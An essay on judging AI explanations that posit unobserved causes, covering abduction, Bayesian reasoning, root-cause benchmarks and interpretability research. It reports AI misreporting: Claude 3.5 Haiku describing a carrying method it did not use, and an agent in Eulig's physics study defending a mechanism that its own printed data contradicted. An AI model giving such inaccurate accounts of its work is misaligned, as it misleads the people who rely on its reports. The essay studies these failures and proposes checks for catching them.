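# Judging AI Explanations That Posit Unobserved Causes

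## How people and machines infer causes they have not observed

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) means concluding that a hypothesis is true, or probably true, because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. A physician reasons this way when diagnosing a disease from symptoms, as does an engineer who traces an outage to a fault that triggered no alarm. Large language models now produce explanations of the same form for clinical cases, computer failures and experimental data. Philosophers have studied IBE for more than a century, mostly under the name "abduction".

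For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 incidents from five cloud systems, deleted the sentences that revealed each cause, and asked language models to infer it. In one incident, on 18 July 2022, Google's cloud customers could open support requests but could not attach files to them for five and a half hours. One model attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database". Google's engineers had traced it to a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads incoming traffic across servers.

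The model named parts that the incident report did not mention, and it was wrong. But a correct answer would have had to name the load balancer, which the report did not mention either. So naming a cause that is absent from the data does not in itself make an explanation wrong. When does evidence justify a system in positing a cause that nobody has observed, and when has the system made one up?

The models did poorly overall. GPT-4.1 and two mid-sized open-weight models proposed 375 root causes for 125 incidents. Annotators marked 26.4% of these as correct, and only seven matched the engineers' account precisely. All three models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the percentage is a poor guide to current performance. A stronger model would still have to go beyond what the report states to identify the correct cause.

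### Deduction, induction and abduction

In a deductive inference, the premises guarantee the conclusion. If every upload passes through a load balancer and a customer has uploaded a file, then that file passed through a load balancer. Most reasoning about the world lacks this guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) divides the rest into induction and abduction, according to what the reasoner relies on to go beyond the premises.

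Induction relies only on observed frequencies. If 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, and Louise is a Flemish college student, you can infer that she probably speaks both. In abduction, you infer something because it would explain what you know. For example, if you know that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, and someone tells you she has just seen them jogging together, you conclude that they have made up. You have no statistics on such cases, but a reconciliation would explain the jogging better than anything else you can think of.

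Abduction can still involve statistics. A person who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour might infer that all elephants are grey, reasoning that this would best explain the sightings. The inference is abductive because it appeals to explanation.

New information can undermine either kind of inference. If you learn that Tim and Harry are former business partners with money matters to settle, their jogging together no longer supports the conclusion that they have reconciled, even though everything you believed before is still true. This matters for any system that diagnoses a failure in progress, because new log entries can make the best explanation a bad one within minutes, even if every earlier entry is still accurate.

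### From a reason to suspect to a reason to believe

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction" for the forming of explanatory hypotheses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he thought inquirers then use deduction to draw testable consequences from a hypothesis and induction to judge it by the test results. Peirce also gave abduction a logical form: someone observes a surprising fact, C; if A were true, C would be "a matter of course"; so there is reason to suspect that A is true.

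Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, tries the schema on a case from chemistry. A burning object goes out in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning consists in combining with oxygen predicts this. So does the older theory that a burning object gives off a substance, phlogiston, into the surrounding air, because a vacuum contains no air to receive it. The two theories contradict each other but both fit the schema, so a chemist can use it to decide what to investigate but not what to believe.

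The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the schema does not produce hypotheses either, since the reasoner must already have thought of A for it to appear in the second premise. He also rejected a more modest reading of Peirce, in which the schema only picks out which ideas deserve a test, because endlessly many hypotheses would account for any fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly replies that accounting for a fact is easier than explaining it satisfactorily, and perhaps only a handful of hypotheses would explain it satisfactorily.

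Gilbert Harman gave explanation a more ambitious job in 1965, in the paper that introduced the phrase "inference to the best explanation". In the passage that opens LibreTexts' *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a textbook chapter, Harman starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and concludes that the hypothesis is true. Since several hypotheses will usually fit, the reasoner must be in a position to reject the others first. Textbooks condense this into a rule:

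> Given evidence E and candidate explanations H1 to Hn, infer that the candidate which best explains E is true.

Each candidate must be a potential explanation, meaning a hypothesis that would explain E if it were true, and the candidates must be rivals. LibreTexts counts an account as a rival only if it directly contradicts the original, so a more detailed version of the same account does not qualify. A model that offers "a storage problem", "a database problem" and "a corrupted database index" may therefore have offered fewer than three rival explanations.

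Philosophers usually judge which explanation is "best" by explanatory virtues such as simplicity, scope and fit with what is already known, but they dispute whether those virtues have anything to do with truth. The best candidate may also be false because nobody thought of the true explanation. Many who accept the general idea behind the rule find it too strong as stated and would infer only that the best candidate is probably or approximately true.

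Peirce's subject and Harman's are easy to confuse because most writers now use "abduction" for Harman's. In its widest sense, the term covers generating candidate explanations, selecting the best one, and inferring that it is true or probably true. Inference to the best explanation (IBE) is the last of these steps.

### Planets, burglars and electrons

The discovery of Neptune is the standard example of IBE succeeding. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus did not keep to the orbit they had calculated for it. Their calculation relied on Newton's theory of gravitation and on the assumption that there were no planets beyond the seven they knew. The theory, that assumption, or some other assumption had to be wrong. Newton's theory had succeeded nearly everywhere else, so an error in it was an unattractive explanation. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently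 proposed instead that an eighth planet was pulling Uranus off course. In 1846 Johann Galle, an astronomer in Berlin, searched near the position Leverrier had calculated and found the planet the same night.

Neptune was a hidden cause in the sense that it was absent from the data it explained, but anyone with a good telescope and the right coordinates could observe it. If you come down in the morning to breadcrumbs, an open jar of jam and an empty milk carton, you infer that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar who stopped to eat would also explain the scene, though less naturally. Whoever it was went unseen but, like Neptune, could have been observed.

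J. J. Thomson argued for the electron at the end of the nineteenth century, while studying cathode rays, the beams that travel between two electrical terminals in a nearly empty glass tube. The rays carried negative charge, an electrostatic force deflected them, and a magnetic force acted on them just as it would on negatively charged bodies moving along the same path. Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays consisted of charged particles of matter. No instrument could then show one of these particles, so the case for them had to rest on what they explained and on whatever further effects they would have.

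Generalising from observations cannot lead to a cause that nobody has observed. Dellsén illustrates this with Francis Bacon, who officially held that science extends observed correlations, for example by concluding that all water boils at 100 °C after seeing several pots do so. Yet Bacon also believed that heat is the motion of parts too small to see. Nobody had observed such parts moving in a hot body, so there was no correlation to extend. Bacon must have been using another kind of reasoning, which allows a person to posit something unobservable because it would explain what everyone can observe.

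A cause that has not been observed can still be of a known kind. Astronomers already knew of other planets when Adams and Leverrier posited one more. Inferring a known kind of cause is called selective abduction, while creative abduction introduces a new kind, as the arguments for oxygen and the electron did. Past cases are more help with selective abduction. Engineers have seen configuration changes break services many times, so they can use their records to estimate how often this happens and to recognize what it looks like. Thomson had no such record for electrons when he argued that they existed.

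The load balancer in the Google incident was unobserved, but it was a familiar kind of thing, and anyone with access to the change history could inspect it. Most causes that AI systems now posit are similar, so they are easier to judge than electrons. A model that proposes a new biological mechanism to explain an experimental result may be closer to Thomson's position.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

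Evidence often makes a hypothesis more credible without settling it, and probability theory offers a way of keeping track. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

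Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) the likelihood and P(H | E) the posterior. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

To use invented numbers for the failed attachments, suppose that a change to the load balancer causes one in ten failures of this service, so the prior is 0.10. Suppose also that attachments fail while new requests still go through in 60% of the failures caused by such a change, and in 10% of failures from all other causes. The overall probability of this pattern is then 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.15. The posterior probability that a load balancer change caused the failure is (0.60 × 0.10) ÷ 0.15, or 0.40.

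The evidence is six times as probable if the load balancer is at fault as it is otherwise, so it raises the probability of that hypothesis from 10% to 40%. The hypothesis is still more likely to be false than true. If no other candidate reaches more than 25%, though, it is the most probable candidate, and if the engineers also judge it the best explanation, under the textbook rule they should infer that it is true. This is one reason so many philosophers want the rule to support only a weaker conclusion.

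The hardest number to estimate is the 10% for "all other causes", because it is an average over every alternative, including causes nobody has listed. A reasoner who has thought of only two alternatives will be guessing at it. Bayes' rule also has no term for explanation, and philosophers still disagree about whether explanatory merit should influence the numbers that go into the rule or the way people revise them.

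### Where AI systems draw such inferences

Research on abduction in language models has inherited the old confusion over the word. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of more than 60 papers, found some researchers using "abductive reasoning" for picking the best hypothesis from a fixed set and others using it for writing an explanation from scratch. They put both under one definition with two stages, generation and selection. Generation, on their account, runs from retrieving a familiar pattern to synthesising a new theory, so it takes in selective and creative abduction alike. (A selective abduction still needs a generation stage, since somebody has to think of the load balancer before anyone can choose it.)

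The most common kind of test gives the model candidate explanations, often as multiple-choice questions, so it tests only how well the model chooses among them. Some benchmarks use medical diagnosis, which philosophers have long treated as a prime example of abduction. In DDXPlus, one of the benchmarks in the survey, a model ranks candidate diagnoses using a patient's findings. In MedCaseReasoning, it reads a clinical case and has to infer the diagnosis without being given candidates. This is closer to what a physician does, because physicians have to think of the possible diagnoses themselves.

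In computing, the same activity is called root cause analysis, which the review *LLM4Log* (2026) defines as identifying the most likely underlying cause of an incident and giving operators evidence they can act on. It is hard because symptoms can appear far from the fault. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of alerts triggered by a single fault and a map of the system's services, machines and data stores. The models had to return a ranked list of hypotheses, each with a suspect component, a type of fault, the path by which the failure had spread and a justification. The map listed the possible suspects, so the models did not have to come up with those themselves.

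*TORAI* (Pham, 2026) describes "blind spots" in real systems, which are services that leave no traces of the requests they handle and so never appear on the graph of which service calls which. Diagnostic methods that search this graph consider only the services on it, so a faulty service in a blind spot is missing from the candidate causes as well as from part of the evidence. *TORAI* does not use the graph and instead ranks causes from whatever measurements the system records.

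Companies already use such inferences in live operations. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google tool called Incident Hypothesis, which gives the engineer on call one credible lead on the cause of a failure and suggests steps for checking it. In controlled comparisons, the tool cut the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. This result measures the tool's usefulness but not how often its leads were correct. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a system for training AI models on new and unreliable hardware. Its diagnostic agents propose that a particular machine is at fault, then query that machine's measurements to confirm or reject the idea. The paper still describes the final diagnosis as a "high-confidence, but still unverified, hypothesis".

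Security teams also infer causes they have not observed. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reviews research on log analysis, in which root cause analysis is the most popular topic. Threat attribution, which means working out who was behind an intrusion, is harder than diagnosing an outage in one respect, because the attacker may have planted evidence to mislead investigators.

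AI systems can also get such inferences right where people have failed for years. A US standard for digital signatures from 2000 includes several long numbers, called seeds, that fix the mathematical curves on which the signatures depend. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, which worried some cryptographers. The favoured story was that an agency employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude found that the seeds came instead from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started from the computer's clock.

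The program's original run in the 1990s can no longer be observed, but anyone can run it again. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, did so to verify the claim. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a mistaken account of its origin would have had practically no chance of reproducing it. In Bayesian terms, the match is likely if the clock story is true and has a probability close to zero if the joke story is true, so even a sceptic who gave the clock story a very low prior would have to accept it. The explanation is still incomplete, because the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and Valsorda has found no good explanation for why the others were left out.

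## What separates a hypothesis from a fabrication

Someone who writes that a change to the load balancer caused an outage may be guessing, suggesting something to check, reporting where the evidence points, or stating a fact. The writer claims a different level of support in each case, but the wording can be the same. A reader who mistakes a guess for a finding may spend hours repairing the wrong machine.

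### How much support a speaker claims

Someone who offers a guess doesn't claim to have evidence for it. An engineer who says "maybe the load balancer?" ten seconds after an alarm hasn't misled anyone, even if she is wrong.

A conjecture worth pursuing comes with reasons to test it, but not yet reasons to believe it. Fischer's *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* traces this idea to the philosopher Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished two contexts in which scientists appraise theories: the context of acceptance, where they choose which competing theory to adopt, and the context of pursuit, where they choose which ideas deserve more work.

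According to Pfister (2022), in *Towards a theory of abduction based on conditionals*, Peirce thought the best hypothesis was the one that inquirers could most easily refute if it was false, and that this mattered far more than whether it was likely. If the load balancer's change history takes a minute to read, engineers should read it first, even if they think a database fault is more probable. *Rationally warranted promise* lists several reasons other philosophers have proposed for pursuing an idea, including how fast it solves scientific problems.

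Biologists studying heredity distinguished between pursuing a hypothesis and accepting it. The theory that chromosomes carry inherited traits explained a great deal, but Pfister notes that biologists accepted it only after experiments showed that chromosomes exist and have the causal power the theory attributed to them. Darwin's hypothesis of heredity, pangenesis, was also a good explanation, but biologists rejected it because it lacked empirical evidence.

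Evidence supports a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable, even if the hypothesis remains improbable overall. In the invented example of the failed attachments, the evidence raised the probability of a load balancer change from 10% to 40%. An engineer could truthfully report that the evidence supports this hypothesis, but she could not yet assert it, because an assertion presents the claim as true and invites other people to act on it without checking.

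### Error, hallucination, confabulation and fabrication

People can make false claims without doing anything wrong. *Research misconduct* (2024), a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, counts fabrication as misconduct but exempts honest error and differences of opinion.

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception with no external stimulus. People who write about AI use the word for almost any false or invented output, from a wrong date to a clinical trial that never took place. *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023) recommends "confabulation" instead, because a model that invents something has not misperceived the user's prompt. Clinicians use that term for people with damaged memories who fill the gaps with false ones without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses it for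 a plausible but untrue response that a model generates once it is committed to answering.

Confabulation is a term for how a false statement arises. An evaluator usually sees only the statement and the evidence, and needs a term for how those two relate:

A speaker fabricates when it presents a claim as found, supported or inferred, but the evidence it has does not support the claim in that way.

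The speaker can be a person or a machine. The evidence available to it is whatever it has read, measured or computed by the time it speaks. An evaluator can apply the definition by asking three questions:

- Does the evidence that the speaker cites exist?
- Does the posit agree with the speaker's own data?
- Does the support that the speaker claims match the support it really has?

None of these depends on whether anyone has observed the cause. They do not settle whether the posit is true, either.

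The match between claimed and real support is partly a matter of degree. A model that writes "almost certainly" when its evidence warrants "probably" has exaggerated. If it writes "the logs show" when no log entry bears on the point, it has fabricated, because it has no support of the kind it claims.

The definition leaves out intent, mainly because nobody knows how to establish a language model's intent. It therefore treats an invented measurement and a badly misread one alike, although most people would call the misreading a slip. That difference matters a great deal for blame, though the US rules also cover people who act recklessly, which Mondaq's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct* defines as acting with indifference to a known risk of fabrication. Intent matters much less to someone deciding whether to rely on an explanation, since the support is missing either way.

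### Three causes that nobody had observed

Google's AI co-scientist is a team of language model agents that proposes and ranks research hypotheses. Biologists at Imperial College London asked it how certain genes move between bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished experiments. Khosrowi recounts in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that its top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism they had found. The system could not have read about those experiments, so it was proposing a cause it had not observed. It presented the mechanism as one of several candidates to investigate, and its evidence supported no stronger claim. If the experiments had contradicted the hypothesis, it would have been an error but not a fabrication, because the system had offered it only as a candidate.

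Suppose a model had correctly blamed Google's attachment failure of July 2022 on the load balancer, but had made up the log entry it quoted as proof. The explanation would be a fabrication even though the cause is real. An evaluator who compared only the final answer with the engineers' report would give it full marks. Engineers who trusted the quoted entry would have fixed the right component by luck, and trusting such an entry next time could lead them to the wrong one.

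Invented support of this kind is common enough that researchers have looked for its origin inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They identified "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how these features affect one another. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Apparently, it recognized his name, which weakened its tendency to decline, but did not reliably remember any of his papers.

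A false explanation can also have strong support. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. These findings strongly suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy. Suppose further tests showed that she instead had gallbladder disease and, separately, long-standing high blood pressure. A physician who had said "this is probably preeclampsia" would have been wrong. But the findings were real and fit the diagnosis, and "probably" fairly described how strongly they supported it. This is the honest error that the US rules exempt, and physicians have to risk it to make almost any diagnosis.

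### A model's account of its own answer

A model that explains how it reached an answer is also positing a hidden cause. The user can see the answer but not the process that produced it, and the model may not be able to see that process either. This makes its explanation a harder case than the outage or the diagnosis.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how, wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But inside the model, the researchers found two paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and leads to a result ending in 5. The paths then combined to give 95.

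The researchers suggest that the model learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying that the model can imitate, but no description of the method it developed.

Carrying the 1 is a good hypothesis about how somebody might get 95. But the model's output described it as the method the model had used, and no carrying of that sort appears in the trace. This false report doesn't make the sum less reliable, since only the account of how the model reached 95 is fabricated.

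The tracing method relies on a simplified replacement for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues say it gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so a step missing from the trace might still have happened. The evidence for the parallel paths is stronger because the researchers also intervened on them. The same feature for 6 and 9 helped the model work out the year 1995 in a journal citation, and when they replaced it with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

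Models can also describe their own reasoning accurately. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found that it computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as its written reasoning said. When it needed the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead to that answer.

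How often, then, can a user rely on such accounts? Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its judgement. Other models then predicted what it would say about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

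gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33%. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This counts against the claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs.

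Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car go straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Each model answered each question only once, so some reversals may be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* objects to tests that compare answers across altered inputs, since a model can give different answers and explanations to the same question.

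An explanation can score well on prediction without describing the real process. The explanation that Claude carries the 1 is false, but it would let anyone predict Claude's answer to 46 + 59, since carrying gives the right sum and Claude presumably does too.

Experiments that interfere with a model's internals suggest that it has real but partial access to its own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes inserting a concept's activity pattern into a model and asking the model about its own state, and reports a limited form of introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. These models could detect an anomaly even when they could not reliably identify the inserted concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as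 "apple". A model in that condition has grounds to report an anomaly but not to name the concept.

Training may narrow the gap between a model's explanation and its actual processing. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after training, models' explanations drew on privileged access to their own mechanisms. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that some failures may come from current training methods rather than a fundamental limit, but it also warns that training a model to report its processing honestly can reduce its general capabilities. For now, a model's account of its own answer is best treated as a hypothesis from a source with some inside information.

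### Whether language models only appear to reason

If a model can describe a calculation that it did not perform, perhaps it can also go through the motions of inferring a cause without inferring anything. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that this is what language models always do. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

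1. A language model writes by choosing a likely next token (a word or part of one) again and again, using statistical patterns that it learned from text.
2. Inferring the best explanation takes more than this. A reasoner has to weigh hypotheses against the evidence and judge whether the winner is true, which requires some grasp of meaning, causes and truth, and some means of checking.
3. Choosing likely tokens includes no such weighing, judging or checking.
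4. People wrote the training text, and much of it records their own reasoning from evidence to explanations. A model trained on it will reproduce the form of that reasoning, and chat interfaces encourage users to take the form for the real thing.
5. The explanatory form of a model's output is therefore no sign that the model has made an inference. Language models have a statistical core and only the appearance of abduction.

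Floridi and colleagues give the example of a car that will not start on a cold morning. A model might suggest a weak battery or thickened oil, then add that, based on the user's description, the battery is the most likely cause. A mechanic who said this would have compared the two causes, but Floridi and colleagues argue that the model adds the sentence because people usually end such answers that way. They also describe "over-abduction", a model's tendency to offer an explanation when a careful person would say that more information is needed.

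They anticipate several objections. Models outperform people on some reasoning tests, but they reply that a model may have learned patterns from many similar problems. They argue that models that write out hidden reasoning before answering are still choosing tokens, and that adding a tool to check hypotheses only confirms that the model lacked the ability on its own.

The weakest step is the claim that choosing tokens includes no weighing. The first premise describes a model's task, but a system can carry out a task by many methods, some of which might involve comparing hypotheses. Finding out which method a model uses takes experiments. In the preeclampsia case, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which one further symptom to ask about, and it proposed visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt didn't contain the word "preeclampsia", but features for it were active,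 along with weaker ones for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

So the model had represented two rival hidden causes, and the leading one controlled what it asked. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the model only reproduces the form of a diagnosis. But this is one simple case. In another, about a man with chest and heart symptoms, the researchers could not tell whether the model was really weighing one diagnosis against the other. Salimi and colleagues list limited understanding of how models carry out abduction internally as one of the field's main gaps.

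Over-abduction is not inevitable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Batkin played, it did not recognize the name and declined to answer. The Karpathy paper shows that this safeguard can fail.

One can also accept the whole argument and question how much follows from it. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, which concerns how a hypothesis arises, from the context of justification, which concerns how good it is. They usually credit Hans Reichenbach with the distinction, although Pfister notes that others drew it earlier. Karl Popper and Carl Hempel held that the discovery of hypotheses follows no logic. Peirce said that an abductive suggestion "comes to us like a flash" and is outside rational control until it has arrived. Requiring hypotheses to come from reasoning would exclude many of the best human ones.

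Valsorda ran the random number generator again and obtained the same elliptic-curve seeds. That justifies Claude's account of the seeds, whether Claude arrived at it by inference or by a process that only resembles inference.

Floridi and colleagues use the same distinction. They welcome models in discovery, as a source of hypotheses that people might not think of, and leave justification to humans. They also allow that a machine's different process may not matter to the content of a hypothesis. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out taking a model's hypothesis seriously as a conjecture.

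Generating hypotheses and judging their plausibility are not fully separate. Pfister points out that plausibility already influences which hypotheses come to mind, since otherwise nobody would find a promising one within a few tries. The source of a hypothesis can therefore be evidence about whether it is true. Engineers who know that a tool's leads have been right half the time have reason to give its next lead a higher prior than a random suggestion.

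Because models learn from explanations that people wrote, they can produce the wording of a careful inference whether or not they made one. A sentence such as "based on your description, the battery is most likely" implies that the model compared possible causes and found the battery the most probable, but a reader should not take the sentence itself as evidence that it did. A model that has only a prompt also cannot measure the battery, however well it reasons.

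### Correct answers with the wrong mechanism

Many AI agents can now take measurements by running code, querying databases and starting simulations, so they can justify claims in some ways that a language model without tools cannot. Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested what such agents do with their own data.

The task comes from particle physics. When a charged particle moves through ice faster than light does in ice, it gives off a flash called Cherenkov light, and detectors buried in the ice record when the photons arrive. Eulig, a physicist at Harvard, gave agents a simulator of one detector and asked them whether arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. The agents could vary the distance between the particle's path and the detector from 10 to 25 metres, and each run simulated 50 particles.

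A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so a short stretch of its track sends a sharp burst of photons to the detector. Scattered light and light from secondary electrons straggle in later. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives spread over about 10 nanoseconds. One good way to tell them apart is the early fraction, the share of an event's photons that arrive within a short window W after the first:

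early fraction = (photons that arrive less than W after the first) ÷ (all photons in the event)

With W at one nanosecond and the detector 10 metres away, this is about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. The standard deviation of the arrival times, a tempting alternative, is nearly the same for both particles at 10 metres but larger for muons at 20 and 25 metres. An agent that tests only one distance can therefore easily draw the wrong general conclusion.

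Eulig ran Claude Opus 4.6 twenty times, five times with each of four prompts. A run counted as "correct answer, wrong mechanism" if the agent's result held up on the data the agent had presented, but the agent either defended the result with physics that the data contradicted or generalized it further than the data supported.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Correct answer, wrong mechanism | What the agents relied on |
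|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | Various measures; none found the early fraction as defined above |
| B | The question, fixed distances and five compulsory steps, one of them a search for errors | 0 of 5 | Mostly the number of photons |
| C | The formula for the early fraction and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | The early fraction, every time |
| D | Both candidate measures and a background text containing a false claim | 1 of 5 | Three timing measures that worked, the spread, and the number of photons |

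That makes 4 of 20. Eulig also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro once with each prompt and found the pattern in 3 of those 8 episodes. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed an almost complete separation at 10 metres, though its own data gave a result barely better than chance. Eulig did not count that episode because its answer was also wrong.

The required steps in prompt B helped Claude only by leading most of its agents to give up on timing. Four of the five computed the early fraction with windows of 5 nanoseconds or more, which were too wide to catch the burst, and then discarded it. Two of the five correctly described the late light from secondary electrons but did not choose the narrow window that this explanation implied. The same steps did not help the Gemini models, both of which gave a wrong mechanism under prompt B.

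Episode 19, which used prompt D, is the most revealing. The background text falsely stated that electrons should produce more early light than muons. The agent computed the early fraction, found that it was higher for muons, and rejected the planted claim, as did all five agents that received it. It then chose the spread in arrival times as its best measure, explaining that the geometry of a muon's track spreads them over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. This explanation implied that muons and electrons would differ most at 10 metres, but the agent's own table gave nearly equal spreads at that distance, 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early fraction, claiming that the direction of the difference was unreliable, although its table showed a higher early fraction for muons at all three distances.

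The agent therefore followed the evidence against someone else's claim but, in the same report, ignored the evidence against its own. A test that only plants false claims and counts how many the agent rejects would have given it a perfect score.

The agents in the three episodes with prompt A made a different mistake. They saw that early light mattered, but they measured the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons have the sharper leading edge. But electron events at that distance contain about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretch the time range and nearly all the rest fall into its first quarter. All three agents correctly limited their measure to short distances but were wrong about why it worked.

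Eulig puts these three in the same category as episode 19 because the simulated events contradict all four explanations, but they are not equally bad. The explanation in episode 19 contradicts figures that the agent had already computed and printed, so it is a fabrication by the definition above. The three agents with prompt A had computed nothing that contradicted their explanations, and their figures seemed to support them. Their explanations look more like ordinary errors of interpretation, made worse by a failure to check. One of the Gemini cases is also milder than the label suggests, because the agent reported that its measure had reversed at 25 metres, though it blamed scattered light and still called the measure robust.

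To catch such cases, Eulig proposes a regime-shift check. A reviewer uses the agent's stated mechanism to predict the direction of a result, such as "the spread is larger for muons", in a nearby setting that the agent did not use to support its claim. The reviewer then looks up the result for that setting or runs one more simulation. If the prediction fails, a person should examine the claim before anyone accepts it. The check takes little work. In all four episodes that it flagged, episode 19 and the three from Gemini, the data were already in the agent's output.

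This check does not catch the three agents with prompt A. For those, Eulig computed the one-nanosecond early fraction on the agents' own events and found that it was higher for muons. That second check works only when the reviewer already knows a sound measure, which is seldom true of a new discovery. Neither check can show that a mechanism is right, since a wrong one may predict correctly at every setting anyone tries.

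The two checks together flagged all seven cases, but Eulig designed them after classifying the episodes, so this result is weak evidence of how many new cases they would catch. Eulig was also the only person who classified the episodes, although the simulation data are public and anyone can recompute the figures. The study covers one simulated detector, with five episodes per prompt for Claude and one for each Gemini model, and the Gemini agents ran in different software. Stronger models have since replaced all three. Eulig therefore claims only that this kind of failure exists and does not estimate how common it is.

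## When data call for a hidden cause

The agents in Eulig's study gave bad explanations of real differences in their data. A model can also explain a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose 200 people have the same illness and 100 of them take a pill. Of those who take it, 40 recover, and so do 40 of the 100 who don't. The recovery rates are the same, so the data give no reason to posit a hidden mechanism by which the pill works. Psychologists call this a null contingency, and they have found that people who see such data often conclude that the pill works.

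In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave this task to three models from 2024. They wrote 100 pairs of a treatment and a complaint and generated ten patient lists for each. Each list covered 20 to 100 patients and showed whether each patient had taken the treatment and whether they had recovered. Recovery was always equally common with and without the treatment. Some pairs used established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, or alternative medicine. Others used placeholders or invented names, such as the medicine "Glimber" for the disorder "Drizzlemorn". Carro and colleagues told the model that it was a doctor or a medical researcher and asked it to rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"), replying with only a number.

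| Model | Mean answer | Median answer | Share of answers that were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 50 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 50 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count every answer above 0 as an illusion of causality, which is too strict. Paracetamol does lower fever, and a doctor who knows this should not abandon that belief because of one list of 20 patients. Equal recovery rates in a small group are also compatible with a modest effect. But the models had no prior information about Glimber, and they rated the invented and placeholder treatments slightly higher, if anything, than the others.

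Carro and colleagues point out that the models may also avoid the ends of any scale. None of the lists described a treatment that worked, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have rated an effective drug higher. Current models that can reason at length or run code could count the patients. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked about events in a text also infer causal relations where none exist.

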